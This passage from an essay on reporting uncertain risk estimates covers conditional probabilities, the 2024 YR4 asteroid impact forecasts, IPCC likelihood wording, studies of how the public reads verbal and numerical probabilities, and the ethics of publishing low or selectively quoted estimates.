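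Lohn suspects that imprecise terms cause some of the disagreement about AI. In one study he cites, a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a group of sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. If both groups were answering the same question, wording can explain little of that difference. It could explain more of the disagreement between public figures who each choose their own question.

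### How "if it arises" gets lost

Suppose the applicants write in a paper that, if the hazard arises, there is a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Their university announces in a press release that researchers put the risk of catastrophe from the hazard at 20%. A newspaper then prints the headline "One in five chance of catastrophe". Both kept the number but dropped the condition that the hazard arises. On the applicants' own figures, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6%, so the headline overstates it by a factor of about 33.

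People can drop the condition from the panel's 10% in the same way. On average, the panel's experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of the catastrophe is about 4% to 8%. This range is rough because it mixes averages with medians and a reader has disputed the 23%. Even so, anyone who repeats the 10% without its condition overstates what the panel said.

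The best protection is to give the unconditional figure first, if the speaker has one, and to state the condition in the same clause as the conditional figure. "A 0.6% chance of catastrophe" is still accurate when quoted without the rest of its sentence.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In February 2025, NASA put the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The numbers are almost the same, but NASA calculated its figure from telescope observations and a model of the asteroid's orbit. The European Space Agency got 2.8% on the same day, while the AI experts disagreed far more widely than the two agencies did.

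A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local region. The probabilities of an Earth impact that NASA and ESA published rose for weeks, then fell sharply within days (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025; ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025, and other ESA updates).

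| Date in 2025 | NASA | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 20–21 February | 0.28% | 0.16% |
| Late February | 0.004% | 0.001% |

Astronomers expect this pattern. They cannot determine an asteroid's exact path, so they calculate the region where it could be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth takes up part of that region. Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid is equally likely to cross any point on a line 1.28 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 427,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations leave the Earth off the line, the chance falls to zero.

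The agencies explained this before it happened. When the impact probability was 1.2%, ESA (2025) told readers that such figures often rise at first and then quickly drop to zero. Paul Chodas, director of NASA's centre for near-Earth objects, told NPR much the same in early February, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. On the day the probability peaked, ESA (2025) wrote that the Earth was filling a larger fraction of the shrinking region the asteroid might pass through.

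Astronomers can publish a 1% chance of impact even if they think the figure will probably rise, because a likely small rise can balance a less likely fall to zero. Suppose the next observation has a two in three chance of raising the figure from 1% to 1.5%, and a one in three chance of cutting it to zero. The average is still 1%. If they expected the figure to rise on average, they should have raised it already. The collapse therefore does not show that 3.1% was a mistake. If astronomers give many asteroids a 3% chance of impact and their methods are sound, about 97 in every 100 will miss.

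The others will hit, and their estimates can rise just as suddenly. On 3 December 2024, three automatic warning systems gave another asteroid, 2024 XA1, about a 1% chance of impact when a telescope in Arizona found it. Within two hours, the first follow-up observations raised this to 100%, and the asteroid struck the atmosphere the same day, according to *The fall of asteroid 2024 XA1 and the location of possible meteorites* (2025). ESA was right to call the rise for 2024 YR4 from 1.2% to 2.8% an expected result, but a reader might have taken this to mean that the rise was not bad news. On the evidence then available, an impact had become more than twice as likely.

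NASA avoided that impression in an earlier update, when the estimated chance of impact was 2.3%, by saying that further observations might rule out an impact or raise the probability. It also said that telescopes could follow the asteroid until April 2025 and would then lose it until about June 2028. The public therefore knew what kind of evidence would change the estimate and when it could arrive. Sometimes the evidence already exists. In 2004, the estimated chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth was briefly 2.7%, until astronomers found images taken three months before its discovery, as *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) recounts.

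An estimate that can change quickly should be reported with its date. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) includes an editor's note that NASA cut its estimate of the risk from 3.1% to 1.5% hours after the story came out.

Anyone announcing an all-clear also needs to specify what is safe. As the estimated risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell sharply, NASA's estimate of the probability that it would hit the Moon rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. That estimate later reached about 4.3%, according to *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). James Webb Space Telescope observations then ruled out a lunar impact too (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

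When the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth had fallen to about 0.004%, the astronomer Richard Binzel told Smithsonian magazine, "That's zero folks!" Rounding to zero does little harm when the asteroid could damage only one region. For an extinction risk, the same rounding could change a decision, because a 0.004% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 320,000 expected deaths.

People who estimate the risk from AI cannot promise that their figures will follow the asteroid's pattern. They have no equivalent of telescope observations to steadily narrow the range of possible futures, and there is no fixed date on which everyone will know the answer.

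### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, describes uncertainty on two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, given in set phrases with numerical ranges. "Very likely" means above 90%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is for a finding and how well that evidence agrees.

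Likelihood and confidence need separate scales. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in that figure, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) note in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Someone who gave 50% to a claim they knew nothing about would state the same likelihood with very low confidence. A probability can still change when confidence in it is high, as when NASA replaced its well-grounded 3.1% estimate the next day.

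Mixing up the two scales can make a statement impossible to interpret. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included a guide to fourteen terms for probability, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence for it was weaker.

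If the applicants for the $50 million programme reported "a 3% chance, with low confidence", the funder would learn how large the risk seems and that a study might be worth paying for. But the funder would still need the applicants' reasons, because people can mean different things by "low confidence", just as they can by "unlikely".

### How readers understand the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the IPCC's phrases as the IPCC intends. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes their survey, which had almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, with a lower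 and an upper limit. One randomly chosen group saw the sentences as published, along with the IPCC's conversion table, while the other saw the numerical range next to each phrase.

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that adding numbers to the words raised the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions from 27% to only 40%.

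Budescu partly blames the definitions, since people ordinarily use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for less extreme probabilities than the IPCC does. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how American participants used the phrases, then tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He recommends changing the definitions and always printing a numerical range beside the phrase.

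Budescu worried that cautious readings would dilute the IPCC's warnings. For a speculative hazard, the same caution would exaggerate the danger, because readers would take "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than intended. The phrases are also too broad for a funder's decision. A hazard with a 0.02% chance of arising and one with a 0.5% chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", but the $50 million programme is worth funding only in the second case.

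Readers can also take two phrases to mean the same probability and still come away with different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read climate forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups took the phrase to mean a chance of around 20%.

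| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the sentence with a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to an outcome outside the range of the models | 60% | 11% |

In a later experiment with 802 people, participants inferred more scientific agreement from a forecast that gave the chance as 10–33% than from one that used "unlikely". The wording made no clear difference to how concerned they were. Speakers can therefore choose "unlikely" to play down a risk, or "a small possibility" to draw attention to it, without saying anything false. A number beside the phrase at least lets readers see when speakers who use different words agree on the chance.

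### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists sometimes leave out the range because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this fear. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

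On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the single figure and the range could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal warning. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

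The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Among 1,531 readers, those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. In the laboratory experiments, adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make people see the figure as uncertain, so a writer who relies on such a word may not be warning readers.

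These results favour publishing a range, but van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, which someone could in principle check. Their widest ranges were also narrow for this subject. One article gave a range of 17,000 to 215,000 for a fall in unemployment, a factor of about 13, whereas the funder's range for the hazard runs from 0.005% to 5%, a factor of 1,000. A range that wide might lead readers to conclude, correctly, that the experts know very little, which would lower their trust in the number.

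### The dispute over precision

Some people think experts should avoid numbers when relying on judgement. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, warns that a numerical probability can convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks what separates a 6 in 10 chance from a 7 in 10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. The US National Intelligence Council has likewise explained that precise figures would imply more rigour than it intended. Readers may also trust a guess as much as a better-founded figure, such as a guessed 3% for AI as much as NASA's 3.1% for an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy is strongest here, because a government may use that misplaced trust to restrict people.

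Defenders of numbers reply that vague words cause mistakes too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report later said they had expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

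Friedman and colleagues measured how much information people lose when they replace numbers with broad categories. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and recalculated its error with the Brier score. The table gives the average increase in error.

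| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases recommended to US intelligence analysts | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three categories, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, as when analysts write only "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' errors grew by such large percentages partly because they were small to begin with. A few questions also pulled up the averages. With two categories, the superforecasters' median increase was 142%. Replacing ordinary forecasters' numbers with a good set of seven phrases lost very little accuracy. This is a strong case against saying only "likely" or "unlikely", but a weaker one against using a carefully defined vocabulary.

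The results for extreme forecasts are the most relevant to speculative dangers. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts in the lowest of seven equal categories, from 0% to 14%, average error rose by 86% for superforecasters and by 3.4% for all forecasters. For all forecasters, error on the median question fell slightly. Some people's very low forecasts were therefore too extreme, and rounding corrected them. A funder can't assume that every applicant who writes 0.02% can distinguish that risk from one of 0.2%.

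But rounding 0.02% to the middle of that category would give about 7%, which is 350 times higher and far above the break-even probability of 0.05%, so no funder could use such a scale for this decision. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, so the experiment does not show that anyone can make fine distinctions about 2100.

Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that broad categories discard information from the most accurate forecasters. Applicants can partly address both concerns by writing "about 3%" instead of "3.17%", labelling it as a judgement and giving a range. If they can't tell 0.005% from 5%, they can write exactly that, which is more informative than "a small but real risk".

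Even if a numerical estimate is labelled, people may repeat it without its range and conditions, and the bare figure then looks more exact than "a small chance" would. Verbal estimates avoid this problem only because they are already vague, which also makes it hard to tell whether people disagree. Two officials can both call a risk "negligible" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a billion, and no later event could show that either was wrong.

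### Choosing which figure to quote

A charity that wants donations and a ministry that wants to keep the public calm can both mislead with accurate quotations. From the same 2022 tournament, the charity could report that a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more. The ministry could report that the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about 32 times lower. Either could also choose whichever average suits its purpose, since a mean can be far above a median. A fair test is whether they would have quoted the same group and the same average if the results had been reversed.

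If each charity quotes its highest estimate, donors end up comparing figures from the most alarmed person in each field, so the charity that has consulted the most people has an advantage. A charity that gives its median estimate and the spread around it will look less urgent, even if its hazard is more likely.

A reassuring figure can mislead when it covers less than the public is asking about. A minister asked whether AI is dangerous might quote the 0.38%, which is an estimate for extinction only. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050. The physicists who promised "no conceivable danger" from CERN's collider went further and gave the public no figure to check.

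Leaving out the probability is perhaps the easiest way to raise an alarm. "This hazard could kill a million people" is equally true whether the hazard has a 5% or a 0.005% chance of arising, though the expected deaths are a thousand times higher in the first case. The phrase "city killer" likewise described the damage asteroid 2024 YR4 could do but not how likely it was, although Scientific American's headline also mentioned the changing risk. Leaving out the severity can mislead too. NASA described 3.1% as the highest impact probability it had recorded for an object of that size or larger, and someone who heard only about a record risk might have imagined a much bigger asteroid.

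Exaggerating an estimate can do harm even if the cause is good and people ignore honest numbers. Donors who later discover the charity's original estimate may distrust the sound parts of its case. Van der Bles, quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, similarly warned that people may react badly if they end up feeling misled by estimates that journalists report as absolutes. Even if nobody finds out, the exaggeration may draw money away from a programme that would have saved more lives.

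### Publishing a low estimate

Suppose a researcher spends a year studying the hazard and concludes that it has a 0.02% chance of arising. This is below the break-even probability of 0.05%, so if the researcher publishes the figure, the $50 million programme could end and colleagues could lose their jobs.

It is reasonable to hesitate. If the hazard has a 5% probability, closing the programme loses $4.95 billion in expected value, whereas keeping it open when the probability is 0.02% loses only $30 million. A research team is also hard to reassemble, and careless readers may take a low estimate as proof of safety.

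But the funder's calculation already includes the difference between those two losses. The break-even probability is as low as 0.05% because the lives at stake are worth so much more than the programme costs. A researcher who raises the estimate to be safe counts that difference twice, and the funder cannot tell. If the cost of rebuilding a team matters, the researcher can state it as a separate argument for the funder to weigh.

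Hiding low estimates also makes high ones less convincing. Suppose an honest study has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the hazard is going to arise and a 10% chance if it isn't. An alarm is then eight times as likely if the hazard is coming, which is enough to raise the funder's estimate from 0.02% to above the break-even probability. Now suppose that half of the researchers who find nothing alarming raise an alarm anyway, to protect the field. The chances of an alarm become 90% and 55%, a ratio of about 1.6, so an alarm raises the funder's estimate to only 0.03%. That is below the break-even probability, so even a true alarm from this field can no longer justify the programme.

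So the researcher should publish the 0.02% estimate with the same details that a high estimate would need. Asking a colleague to check it first is reasonable if the researcher would do the same for an alarming result. The paper should also give the break-even probability, because a cheap study may still be worth funding when the estimate is low.

Researchers don't have to publish every passing guess. But a researcher who has publicly given a high estimate of a risk and now believes it is 0.02% should say so. Otherwise funders and journalists will keep quoting the old figure, and people will spend money based on an estimate its author no longer believes.
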